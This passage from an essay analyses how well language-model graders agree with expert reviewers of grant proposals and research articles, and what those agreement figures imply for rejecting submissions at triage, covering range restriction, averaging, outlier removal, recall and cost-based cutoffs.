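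Other recent comparisons are less careful. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 machine-written proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated with the average of the two experts at 0.51 to 0.59, which the paper calls comparable. But a third expert could be expected to correlate with that average at about 0.63. *InsightPro* may have the same problem. If GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 is its typical correlation with one expert, it matched the experts' 0.57. If the 0.59 is its correlation with the mean of all three experts, it should be compared with about 0.68 instead.

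Chen and colleagues may have made the opposite mistake, overstating how well human reviewers agree. They report a correlation of 0.58 between a single human reviewer and the mean of the human scores, well above Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.46, but the mean appears to include that reviewer's own score. Three reviewers who scored at random would each have a correlation of 0.58 with the mean of all three, so the human advantage may be partly or wholly an artefact.

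The Swedish comparison between a model and a panel has a similar weakness, which Sandström and Thelwall acknowledge: individual reviewers probably agree with each other less than panels do. If each panel's score were the average of five reviewers' scores, a correlation of only 0.25 between individual reviewers, similar to that among the British reviewers, would be enough to produce the 0.62 correlation between panels. A reviewer outside the panel would then correlate with its score at about 0.39, not far above the best model's 0.33.

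### Whether disagreement among experts excuses a low rho

Sandström and Thelwall argue that weak to moderate correlations should be read in light of how much experts disagree, and not "as evidence of fundamental inadequacy". This defence of the model has some merit, because a rho of 0.26 would be poor if experts agreed perfectly but is respectable when one expert would reach only about 0.34 against the same mean of three.

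Disagreement among experts is only a partial defence of the model. Sandström and Thelwall think it unlikely that grant review is too hard for anyone to do consistently, because the Swedish panels agreed much better with each other than with the models. At the British panel stage, panel members agreed with one another better than reviewers did, so if noisy expert scores were the main obstacle, the model should have correlated better with a panel member than with a reviewer. Instead, its correlation was 0.14 with a panel member and 0.19 with a reviewer. Noise can't explain that difference, though the shortlisting and the extra material that panel members read may explain some of it.

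For a funder that wants to reject weak proposals early, the more important question is how many good ones it would lose. Suppose a call receives 500 proposals, and the 100 with the highest mean scores from three reviewers are worth keeping. The funder rejects the third that the model ranks lowest. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves and correlate at 0.26, about 21 of the 100 would be rejected. A lottery would lose 33, a fourth human reviewer acting alone about 17, and a perfect grader about three.

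Noise in the reviewers' scores therefore accounts for very little of the loss. Low agreement between experts makes the model look better, but the funder would lose the same 21 proposals if the experts had agreed perfectly and the model's rho had still been 0.26.

One good point in the defence's favour is that some of the 21 were in the top 100 only because they drew generous reviewers, and a different three reviewers would have left them out. If the aim is to keep the 100 proposals with the highest ideal scores, the model would lose about 15 of them and a single human reviewer about 11. Losing 15 is a real improvement on losing 21, but no funder can observe ideal scores, and 15 is still a lot of good proposals to reject unread.

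Based on these estimates, the model seems more suitable as one of several reviewers, a role Thelwall and colleagues also suggest, than as the only judge at triage. The British calls used average scores for shortlisting, so one harsh reviewer could not remove a proposal alone. The estimates depend on the bell curves, but the real proposals could provide a direct count. According to the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, the project behind the British study also aims to simulate the use of model scores in the review process.

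### Do expert scores predict good research?

Reliability does not measure errors that reviewers share. The Swedish applications are well known because Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used them in 1997 to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. If all the reviewers had the same prejudice, they would agree more, and a model grader with a rho of 1 would reproduce that prejudice in full.

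Expertise can distort scores too. Thelwall and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers are harsher on proposals in areas they know well, so proposals that no specialist reads have an advantage. Thelwall and colleagues still prefer experts as the standard because experts have, or should have, real knowledge of the subject, whereas they regard the models as clever pattern matchers. Experts may also be quicker to see the value of work on something new, such as an emerging virus.

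Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015) compared expert scores with the later output of more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even after adjusting for the applicants' track records. In a 2016 reply, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the same data using only grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles. Within this group, they found that the scores were poor at distinguishing productive projects from unproductive ones.

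Both findings can be true. Expert scores may separate strong proposals from mediocre ones but be of little use for ranking the best, among which a funder with a low success rate has to choose. Because rejected proposals produce no results, neither analysis can show how many good projects the experts turned away.

Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on the experts' and the model's rankings of accepted proposals at the neutron source. Neither ranking clearly separated proposals that led to publications from those that led to none. The researchers also calculated the average position in each ranking that publications came from, on a scale from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top). For one instrument, it was 0.48 for the model and 0.47 for the experts, and for another it was 0.54 and 0.51. They conclude that the model was no worse than the human reviewers at finding proposals likely to lead to publications.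 A random ranking would average 0.5, so by this test it would also have been no worse than the reviewers.

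## How the sample and the level of averaging change the coefficient

A grader's correlation with experts depends on which submissions are in the sample and on whether the scores are compared one by one or as group averages. In tests on published British research, versions of ChatGPT have had correlations from −0.12 to 0.905, and much of the difference has little to do with how well the model judges any single paper.

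### Scores from the Research Excellence Framework

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a periodic national assessment used to divide about £2 billion a year in block grants among UK universities. For the 2021 round, 1,120 experts in 34 fields scored 185,594 pieces of research, mostly journal articles, for originality, significance and rigour. The possible scores were 1* (recognised nationally), 2* (recognised internationally), 3* (internationally excellent) and 4* (world-leading).

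The organisers destroyed the scores of individual articles and published only how many outputs in each department received each score. Researchers who test a grader on these articles therefore usually give every article its department's average score. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) notes that this substitute weakens correlations and can mislead if the model favors a kind of research that one department produces more often than others.

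Comparing a grader's scores with departmental averages instead of individual expert scores can severely weaken the correlation. Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025), in *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, calculated from the published counts that individual expert scores in clinical medicine have a correlation of only 0.226 with departmental averages. Departments account for about 5% of the variation in scores, and the rest is between articles from the same department. A grader that reproduced every expert score exactly would therefore have a correlation of 0.226 in this test.

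Departmental averages are still useful for comparing graders within a field. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) points out that, if there is no departmental bias, a higher correlation with the averages means a higher correlation with the hidden individual scores. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) partly checks the averages against 500 papers whose individual scores were available. These individual scores were related to abstract complexity in much the same way as departmental averages were in a set of 39,832 articles. This supports using the averages to find the direction of a relationship, but not its strength.

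### From philosophy to psychology

Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, took up to 200 articles from each of the 34 fields. ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each title and abstract 30 times. The correlation between its mean scores and the departmental averages was −0.12 in clinical medicine and positive in every other field, ranging from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience.

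In most of the fields behind these figures, half the articles came from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest, so that departmental averages would be a better guide to the individual scores. Thelwall and Yaghi acknowledge that a sample from all departments would almost certainly give lower correlations. The test also differed between fields, because the gap between the top and bottom groups' averages was 0.27 points in one field and about 1.7 in psychology, where it was widest.

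The top psychology articles came from Imperial College London and were mostly neuroscience, such as a study of nerve regeneration in rodents. The bottom group included a study of psychotherapists working remotely during the pandemic. If we treat the sample as two equal groups, a rho of 0.78 means the model ranked an article from the top group above one from the bottom group about 95% of the time. A grader that could only tell neuroscience from social science might do nearly as well, and we can learn little from the result about how well the model would rank two neuroscience papers.

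Thelwall and Yaghi also estimated the highest correlation a perfect grader could reach in each field. In many fields, the model's correlation was so close to this limit that they call the result implausible. One explanation they consider is that strong departments write more ambitious abstracts. Another is that the model identified some papers and had information about the departments' published results, though its reports showed no sign of this.

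The negative result in clinical medicine depended on the choice of departments. Thelwall and Yaghi repeated the test with a partly different set of articles and got almost the same result. But when Thelwall, Jiang and Bath had the same model score all 9,872 clinical medicine articles with usable abstracts, they found a positive Pearson correlation of 0.134, against the maximum of 0.226.

Two departments in the earlier sample, Leicester and Warwick, were exceptions to the general pattern. Leicester had the highest REF average of 31 departments but the sixth-lowest average from ChatGPT, while Warwick had the second-lowest REF average and the second-highest from ChatGPT. Even in a sample of 200 articles, one or two unusual departments can reverse the result if the articles come from only a few departments.

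### Averaging over departments

When Thelwall, Jiang and Bath averaged ChatGPT's scores over all the articles from each department, the correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.395, although the scores for individual articles stayed the same.

Averaging raises a correlation because errors on different articles partly cancel, while real differences between departments remain. Let r be the grader's correlation with expert scores for single articles, b the correlation between those expert scores and the departmental averages, and m the number of articles per department. If the grader's errors on different articles are unrelated,

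department-level correlation = rb / √(r²b² + (1 − r²)/m)

Suppose a grader judges clinical medicine articles only as well as the best model judged British grant proposals, with an r of 0.26. There are about 318 articles per department, and b is 0.226. The grader's correlation would then be:

| What is compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each article's model score with its department's average expert score | 0.06 |
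| Each article's model score with its own expert score | 0.26 |
| Each department's average model score with its average expert score | 0.74 |

All three figures describe the same grader and the same articles.

The highest correlation in this literature, 0.905, is between departmental averages. It comes from Thelwall (2026), *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, which tested three models on 107,212 REF articles. The newest model, ChatGPT-5 mini, produced this figure and had stronger correlations overall than the older two. In a field with clinical medicine's numbers, a grader would need a correlation of only about 0.47 on single articles to reach 0.905 for departments. Thelwall notes as a limitation that the study did not assess the scores' practical value for decisions.

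The departmental figure is the relevant one for some decisions. The REF distributes money to universities based on many articles at once, so errors on individual articles partly cancel out and matter less. A funder at triage decides on one submission at a time, so the errors don't cancel out in this way.

Averaging also does not remove errors that a department's articles share. Dividing 0.134 by the maximum of 0.226 suggests that ChatGPT's correlation with the hidden scores of single clinical medicine articles is about 0.59. If its errors on different articles were unrelated, the formula would predict a department-level correlation of about 0.95, but the actual correlation was 0.395, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.66. ChatGPT therefore seems to make similar errors on articles from the same department, perhaps because departments differ in their topics and in the journals they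 publish in. The estimate of 0.59 is doubtful for the same reason, since it also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the department.

The REF also covers case studies in which departments describe their research's effect on society. In *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025), the model's scores for individual case studies correlated with departmental averages at between 0.18 in economics and 0.56 in psychology. When the scores were averaged by department, the highest correlation was 0.71, in sport and exercise sciences. An earlier version of the study (2024) found that the correlation also depended on which parts of the case study the model received. It was 0.34 when the model received the title and summary, but as low as 0.14 when it received other parts of the text. Given enough information, the model awarded almost every case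 study 4*, which left few differences between scores to correlate.

Correlations can be high even without averaging over articles. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) tested the model on environment statements, in which each department describes the setting it provides for research. Most fields had correlations between 0.65 and 0.80, which is high for single documents, though classics and clinical medicine had no significant rank correlation. These results are weak evidence about how the model would rank proposals, because a statement combines narrative with data about an entire department, and differences between departments may be easier to see on paper than differences between two research ideas.

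Averaging several runs on the same submission does improve the score that a funder would use. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, Thelwall (2024) scored 51 of his own articles on the REF scale and had ChatGPT-4 score each of them 15 times. Single runs correlated with his scores at 0.28 on average, and the mean of all 15 runs correlated at 0.51. The formula for averaging several reviewers predicts 0.52 when applied to the runs.

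### Range restriction

The correlation of 0.51 depended on which articles were in the set. Thelwall had included unpublished articles that he thought substandard or that journals had rejected, to cover the full range of quality. The correlation fell to 0.20 for the 34 articles he had scored at 2.5* or higher, and was 0.25 for the 24 at 3* or higher. He concluded that ChatGPT struggles to make fine distinctions.

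Some fall would be expected even from a grader that was equally good at every level. Removing the weakest articles leaves smaller differences in quality to detect, while the grader's errors stay as large as before. This is called range restriction. If r is the correlation in the full pool, and u is the standard deviation of the expert scores in the restricted sample divided by their standard deviation in the full pool, then

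restricted correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For scores that follow a bell curve, u is 0.60 in the top half. The formula also applies to a sample of only the best and worst submissions. Such a sample has a wider spread than the full pool, so u is above 1 and the correlation rises.

| Sample, by expert score | Weaker grader | Stronger grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Top half | 0.17 | 0.41 |
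| Top fifth | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Top and bottom tenths only | 0.45 | 0.80 |

(The formula is for Pearson correlations and is approximate for rho.) The weaker grader tested on the best and worst tenths would look better than the stronger one tested on the top half.

Thelwall published how many articles he gave each score, so the formula can be applied to the 51 articles. The standard deviation of his scores was 0.85 for all 51, 0.58 for the 34 and 0.42 for the 24. Range restriction alone would lower the correlation from 0.51 to about 0.37 for the 34 articles and 0.28 for the 24. The observed correlations of 0.20 and 0.25 are lower, but the samples are small, and the confidence intervals (−0.15 to 0.50 and −0.18 to 0.59) include the predicted values. ChatGPT may be worse at fine distinctions, as Thelwall suspects, but the data are also consistent with it being equally good at fine and coarse ones.

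The correlation from a restricted sample does not always need correcting. If a funder wants a grader to choose among shortlisted proposals, the correlation within the shortlist is the relevant one, even if the grader does better on the full pool. For triage, the correlation on the full pool is the relevant one, because the grader must assess every submission. A test that used only shortlisted or funded proposals would probably understate the grader's performance at triage.

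### The lower correlations with UKRI panels

Range restriction might explain why the best model in Thelwall and colleagues' British grant study correlated less well with panel members' scores (0.17) than with reviewers' scores (0.26), since panel members scored only shortlisted proposals. If the top half by reviewer score had been shortlisted, the formula would reduce 0.26 to 0.16, close to the observed 0.17.

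The match is misleading, because range restriction should also have reduced agreement among the experts, yet panel members agreed with one another more closely than reviewers did. Correcting for disagreement among the experts gives the model an estimated correlation with an ideal score of about 0.23 for panel members, compared with 0.38 for reviewers.

If three reviewers had scored each proposal, shortlisting half of the proposals would lower the coefficient from 0.38 to about 0.32, and shortlisting a quarter would lower it to about 0.31. The effect is modest because funders shortlist on noisy scores, which narrows the range of ideal scores much less than the range of observed ones. On these assumptions, range restriction explains less than half of the actual fall. The extra material that panel members read may explain some of the rest.

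There is some evidence within the panel stage that the spread of scores matters:

| Call | Standard deviation of panel scores | Model and one panel member | Two panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science 1 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Social science 2 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Engineering 1 | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Engineering 2 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The model's correlation rises with the spread in every row. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the wider spread in engineering may have made correlations easier to detect. But with only four calls, other differences between the fields could have produced the same pattern.

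The panel and the reviewers used different scales, so the spreads of their scores cannot be compared directly. A better test would be to recalculate the model's correlation with the reviewers' scores using only the shortlisted proposals. The experts and the scale would stay the same, so any fall in the correlation would come from the change of sample.

### Pooling fields or calls

Combining several calls in one calculation can create a correlation that exists in none of them. In this invented example, a funder has two calls with four submissions each:

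| Call | Submission | Expert score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | B | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 | C | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1 | D | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | E | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | F | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 2 | G | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | H | 3.3 | 4.4 |

Within each call, rho is zero. Across all eight submissions it is 0.76, because both the experts and the model gave higher scores in call 1. The model would not help in choosing between submissions to the same call.

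Pooling can also lower the coefficient of a model that ranks submissions well within each call. If the model ranked the submissions in each call perfectly but scored everything in call 2 above everything in call 1, the pooled rho would be −0.52. Pooling the two British social science calls would have a similar but much smaller effect, because the model gave higher scores in the call where the experts gave lower ones. If its correlation with the experts were 0.25 within each call, pooling would reduce it to about 0.19. Thelwall and colleagues avoided this by calculating a correlation for each call and averaging the four.

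Researchers who work with REF scores usually calculate a separate correlation for each field because average scores differ between fields. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) did this for Google's Gemma model and found positive correlations in nearly all fields, but most were below 0.3.

Sandström and Thelwall had too few Swedish applications to do this. Their 142 applications went to specialist panels under three programmes with different mandates, and they combined the scores. They acknowledge that this assumes scores from different programmes mean the same thing, which may not be true. The resulting correlation could be too high or too low, depending on whether the models gave higher scores to the programmes and panels whose experts scored generously.

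A pooled correlation is still the right measure when submissions from different fields compete for the same money, because a grader's preference for a field then affects who gets funded. Thelwall and Yaghi found that ChatGPT's average score was higher than the REF experts' in the health and natural sciences, but close to theirs or lower in many other fields. A funder that ranked all fields together by ChatGPT's scores would favor the health and natural sciences, even if the model ranked articles well within every field. The funder would need both the pooled correlation and the correlation within each field.

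### Removing outliers

Ding and colleagues reached a rho of at least 0.5 in every round of neutron-source proposals only by removing the 10% with the largest disagreements, a step that would raise almost any correlation. If both sets of scores are normally distributed and on the same scale, dropping the 10% of submissions with the largest gaps between the two scores would raise a correlation of 0.60 to about 0.73, and the British study's 0.26 to about 0.46. A grader whose scores were unrelated to the experts' would get a correlation of 0.23.

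Removing an outlier makes sense when there is independent evidence that the data point is wrong, such as a scanning error that garbled a proposal. Disagreement with the experts is not such evidence, because the correlation is supposed to measure disagreement. Removing proposals for that reason also excludes the cases that matter most for triage. If the experts rank a proposal second out of 40 and the model ranks it 38th, the model would reject one of the best proposals in the round. That proposal accounts for 0.12 of the gap between rho and 1, and it would be among the first removed as an outlier.

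Ding and colleagues also sensibly propose that review committees investigate the outliers. But a committee can identify outliers only after experts have scored every proposal. At triage the funder has only the model's ranking, so it cannot tell which tenth of the proposals to set aside as outliers.

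## Which submissions a triage cutoff wrongly rejects

Two model graders can have the same Spearman correlation with expert rankings, yet one can cause much more harm than the other when its rankings are used to reject submissions. In this invented example, experts rank ten submissions from 1 (best) to 10, and the funder has money for the top three. To save reviewing time, the funder rejects the three submissions that a grader ranks lowest.

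| Expert rank | Grader A's rank | Grader B's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Grader A puts the experts' favourite in eighth place, which moves the next seven submissions up by one. Grader B keeps the top three in order, but swaps the fourth with the ninth and shuffles the fifth, sixth and seventh. The squared rank differences add up to 56 in both cases, so both graders have a rho of 0.66. The funder rejects the experts' favourite if it uses Grader A, whereas with Grader B it rejects the submissions the experts ranked fourth, eighth and tenth, none of which it would have funded.

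Kendall's tau-b is even less help here, because it gives the wrong grader the higher score. It is 0.69 for Grader A, whose one mistake reverses only seven pairs, and 0.51 for Grader B, whose smaller mistakes reverse 11.

In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 in several ways, including rating each paper from 1 to 10 and comparing papers in pairs. They converted the comparisons into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. Rho with the reviewers' scores was 0.42 for the direct ratings and 0.41 for the comparisons. When Huang and Zhou treated any score below 6 as a rejection, the direct ratings rejected 4.3% of the 140 papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the comparisons rejected 66.4%.

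The paper calls the first result "reject blindness" and treats it as a fault, which it would be if the model were making the final decision. At triage, the comparisons did more harm. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that the direct ratings rejected only six papers, all of which reviewers had scored below 6, so using them would have saved almost no reviewing. The comparisons rejected 129, including 36 (39%) of the 92 papers that reviewers had scored at 6 or higher.

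Most of this difference came from where the cutoff fell on each scale. Huang and Zhou repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, making each method reject the same share as the reviewers did. The direct ratings then agreed with the reviewers' decisions slightly better than the comparisons did (a kappa of 0.11 versus 0.08).

### Recall and the wrong-rejection rate

The wrong-rejection rate is the share of fundable submissions that triage removes, and recall is the share it keeps. Funders may also report how many of the rejected submissions were fundable, but this figure can make a poor grader look good.

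Suppose a funder receives 500 submissions, of which 100 are fundable. On a grader's advice it rejects 250, including 35 of the fundable ones. Recall is 65% and the wrong-rejection rate is 35%. But only 14% of the rejected submissions were fundable, so the funder could truthfully report that 86% of its rejections were correct, although rejecting 250 at random would have given 80% on average.

The usual statistical names are ambiguous. Many authors call the wrong-rejection rate, 35% in this example, the false negative rate. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, use "false negative rate" for the share of rejected applicants who belonged among the best, which would be 14% here.

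Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the experts', is an even worse guide to triage. Rejecting every submission in Huang and Zhou's full set would have given an accuracy of 59.5% and a recall of zero, and none of the methods they tested was more accurate.

Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, argue that early screening should prioritize recall. The language model they tested on an Indian funding call excluded 175 of the 323 proposals that a committee had selected.

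### From a correlation to an expected loss

When a study reports only rho, we can estimate its grader's recall by assuming that expert scores and model scores are jointly normal. Under this assumption, each set of scores follows a bell curve, the expected model score rises in a straight line with the expert score, and the scatter around that line is the same at every expert score. Bartoš and Martinková use the same approach to estimate how often panels of human reviewers select the wrong applicants, but they use the reviewers' reliability where we use the correlation between model and expert scores.

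Suppose the top fifth of submissions by expert score are fundable. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert rho to a Pearson correlation, r. For jointly normal scores, r = 2 sin(π × rho/6), which turns 0.26 into 0.27 and 0.60 into 0.62.
2. Put both sets of scores on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A submission is then fundable if its expert score, x, is above 0.84. The model's cutoff, c, is 0 if the funder rejects the bottom half and −0.84 if it rejects the bottom fifth.
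3. For a submission with expert score x, the model's score has a mean of rx and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance that it falls below the cutoff is Φ((c − rx)/√(1 − r²)), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value.
4. Average this chance over all the fundable submissions.

The average fundable submission has an expert score of 1.40. At a rho of 0.26, its model score has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.96, so it has about a 35% chance of being in the bottom half of model scores.

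The table shows the share of fundable submissions that the funder would lose:

| Submissions rejected | By lottery | Grader with rho 0.26 | Grader with rho 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tenth | 10% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Bottom fifth | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Bottom half | 50% | 35% | 15% |

The lower rho is the British result from Thelwall and colleagues. The higher is close to the 0.62 that Sandström and Thelwall found between pairs of panels, so it represents a grader that agrees with a panel about as well as another panel does.

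Even with that grader, a funder that rejected the bottom half would lose about one fundable submission in seven. The choice of cutoff matters as much as the choice of grader. A funder would lose fewer fundable submissions by rejecting the bottom tenth with the weaker grader than by rejecting the bottom half with the stronger one.

The graders also differ in which fundable submissions they wrongly reject. With a grader whose rho is 0.60 and a cut at the bottom fifth, a submission that barely qualifies as fundable has a 4% chance of rejection, while one that beats 99% of the field has a 0.2% chance. The funder therefore loses mostly borderline submissions, which it can replace with others nearly as good. With a grader whose rho is 0.26, the chances rise to 13% and 6%, so outstanding submissions are only about half as likely to be rejected as borderline ones.

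All these figures are averages, and a small trial can easily miss a serious problem. If ten submissions are fundable and each has a 10% chance of rejection, triage has roughly a one in three chance of rejecting none of them.

### Uneven errors

The joint-normal model assumes that a grader is equally accurate at every level of submission quality. If the grader's accuracy varies with quality, the model's estimates can be badly wrong.

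Suppose a grader puts the weaker four-fifths of submissions in perfect order but scatters the fundable fifth at random through the list. It might do this if it recognized ordinary faults reliably but could not judge ambitious work. In a long list, its rho would be about 0.64. Under the joint-normal model, a grader with that rho would lose less than 2% of fundable submissions by rejecting the bottom fifth. This grader would lose 20%, the same share as if submissions were rejected at random.

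A second grader might identify the fundable fifth perfectly but order submissions at random within that group and within the rest. Its rho would be only 0.48, yet it would lose no fundable submissions even if the funder rejected the bottom half. It would be much better for triage than the first grader, despite its lower rho.

Bartoš and Martinková tested their version of the calculation on simulated data. It worked well when the scores met its assumptions. When the researchers reversed the ratings of a tenth of the applicants, it overestimated how many of the best applicants the procedure would select. When a few applicants were far better than the rest, the estimate could be too high or too low, depending on how many applicants were selected.

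One study lets us compare the calculation with a direct count. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tests AIPR, a manuscript-review tool that Georgantas develops, on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 150, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 50 for talks, its highest category. Running on GPT-5.4-mini, the tool scored each paper out of 100, and the scores correlated with the reviewers' mean ratings at a rho of 0.52. Georgantas fixed the hypotheses and the definition of a low score before comparing any scores with outcomes.

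The lowest-scoring fifth contained 59 papers. The conference had rejected 53 of them, accepted four as posters and chosen two for talks. For a rho of 0.52, the joint-normal model predicts one or two talks in that group, which is about right, but 11 or 12 accepted papers in total, nearly twice the actual six. The tool was therefore better at the bottom of the range than its rho suggests. (The comparison is rough, because the ratings and the final decisions are not the same thing and the sample contained far more accepted papers than a normal year's submissions would.)

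Georgantas also ran the tool on a larger model, GPT-5.4, for 100 of the papers. The conference had rejected all 15 papers in the lowest band, but with so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share rejected extends down to 80%.

The two models' scores had a rho of 0.81, but only 59% of the papers in the smaller model's bottom fifth were also in the larger model's bottom fifth. If a funder that rejected the bottom fifth at triage switched from one model to the other, about four in ten of the rejected submissions would be different. Many of these would be weak either way, but their authors might reasonably question why the choice of model determined the outcome.

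### When skipping the review is worth it

Some wrong rejections may be acceptable if triage saves enough. A funder should reject a submission without full review only if

probability that it is fundable × value lost if it is < cost of reviewing it

When triage wrongly rejects a project, the funder spends the money on another submission. The loss is the difference in value between the two projects, which is usually less than the rejected project's whole value.

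Suppose, for illustration, that a full review costs £500 and losing a fundable submission costs £20,000. Rejecting a submission without full review then saves money only if its chance of being fundable is below 500/20,000, or 2.5%. If the top fifth of submissions are fundable, about 10% of those the grader ranks in the bottom fifth are fundable at a rho of 0.26, and about 2% at a rho of 0.60, so only the stronger grader meets the limit.

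In a call with 500 submissions, rejecting the bottom fifth saves 100 reviews, or £50,000. The weaker grader would wrongly reject about ten fundable submissions, worth roughly £200,000. The stronger one would wrongly reject about two, worth £39,000, so the funder would save £11,000 overall.

Even with the stronger grader, the funder should not reject the whole bottom fifth. The 2% chance of being fundable is an average over that group, and the chance is higher near the cutoff than at the very bottom. It is about 4% at the cutoff and falls to 2.5% only in the bottom 13%. Rejecting only that 13% would leave the funder £17,000 ahead instead of £11,000. With the weaker grader, whose rho is 0.26, the chance is below 2.5% for fewer than one submission in 10,000, so a funder that rejects only submissions below 2.5% should reject almost nothing.

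AIPR's lowest band would not meet the limit either. Georgantas calculates that, at the conference's real acceptance rate of 27.4%, the conference would have accepted about 4.3% of the papers in that band.

The result depends heavily on the amounts. If losing a fundable submission cost less than about £3,750, even the weaker grader could reject the bottom fifth. This gives some support to Thelwall and colleagues' suggestion that a funder might accept a model's decisions for grants too small to justify the cost of expert review.

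The rule counts only the reviewing that triage saves, but triage could also improve the final selection by removing weak work that reviewers would have let through. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper on journals, finds that triage makes a journal's endorsement more credible only if it removes a larger proportion of the bad papers that reviewers would have endorsed than of the genuine ones. If reviewers already reject all the marginal work that triage targets, stricter triage shortens the queue but makes the endorsement less credible. For a funder that trusts its full review, the main benefit of triage is therefore saved time, which has to be weighed against every wrong rejection.

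### Measures that concentrate on the cutoff

Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023) note in *Weighting by Tying* that rho and Kendall's tau weight every position in a ranking equally. Several other measures focus on part of the ranking. We can compare these measures by adding a Grader C to the opening example. Grader C reverses the order of the top seven submissions and puts the last three where the experts put them. This is a bad ranking, but the funder would reject only the bottom three and lose nothing it wanted.

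| Measure | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Top-weighted tau | 0.34 | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Partial area near the cutoff | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall at 7 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recall at k is the share of fundable submissions that are among the k the grader ranks highest. Here k is 7, the number that go on to full review. Precision at k is the share of those k submissions that are fundable, which is two of seven for Grader A and three of seven for the others. With k fixed, precision and recall always rank graders in the same order, but precision shows how much of the full review goes to submissions the funder will not fund.

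Both measures need a grader whose scores separate the submissions. In Huang and Zhou's smaller sample, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest direct rating, so the model's ratings could not identify a top 20.

The ROC curve plots the share of fundable submissions that survive against the share of unfundable ones that survive, at every possible cutoff. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen fundable submission ranks above a randomly chosen unfundable one. Mistakes at cutoffs the funder would never use greatly reduce this area for Grader C.

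A partial area avoids this by using only a section of the curve. According to *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016), search systems that need accuracy at the top of the list use the left end, where few unwanted items get through. Triage needs the right end, because a funder that rejects at most three of the ten submissions lets through at least four of the seven unfundable ones. The partial area in the table therefore covers the range from four-sevenths to one, and is rescaled so that a perfect grader gets 1. It is useful when a funder knows roughly but not exactly how many submissions it will reject.

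Top-weighted correlations count mistakes near the top of the list more heavily. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, proposes a version of Kendall's tau that weights a pair of submissions ranked i and j by 1/i + 1/j. Swapping the first and second submissions then counts about seven times as much as swapping the ninth and tenth. Grader A's mistake has little effect on plain tau-b but lowers this version noticeably.

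In a test of triage, the experts' ranking is the standard, so it should set the weights, as it does in the table. If the model's ranks set them instead, Grader A scores 0.74 and Grader B 0.71, because Grader A placed the submission it misjudged eighth, where it counts for little. When neither ranking is the standard, Vigna averages the two versions, which here would hide part of the mistake.

Top-weighted measures suit a funder that wants a model to choose winners. For triage they penalize the wrong errors, as the example of Grader C shows. Most of the weight falls on the order of the top seven, which doesn't affect which submissions pass the cutoff.

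Another easily interpreted measure is how much a decision improves on chance. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls this recovery, where 0% is no better than a random choice and 100% is as good as a perfect one. In a test with 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 scored four chatbot responses to each prompt. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but choosing the response it scored highest gave a recovery of only 21%. For triage, recovery is the share of a lottery's wrong rejections that the grader avoids. In the joint-normal model, when the cutoff rejects the bottom fifth, recovery is 48% at a rho of 0.26 and 90% at 0.60. When it rejects the bottom half, recovery falls to 30% and 70%.

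Good recall at one cutoff doesn't guarantee good recall at another. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a recommendation system with an LLM judge, argues that a test validates the whole combination of model, prompt, scale and threshold, and that agreement with human ratings does not justify a new threshold. A funder that tested a grader with a cutoff rejecting the bottom tenth would need to test it again if it raised the cutoff to reject the bottom third in a busy year.

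### The case for using a weak grader

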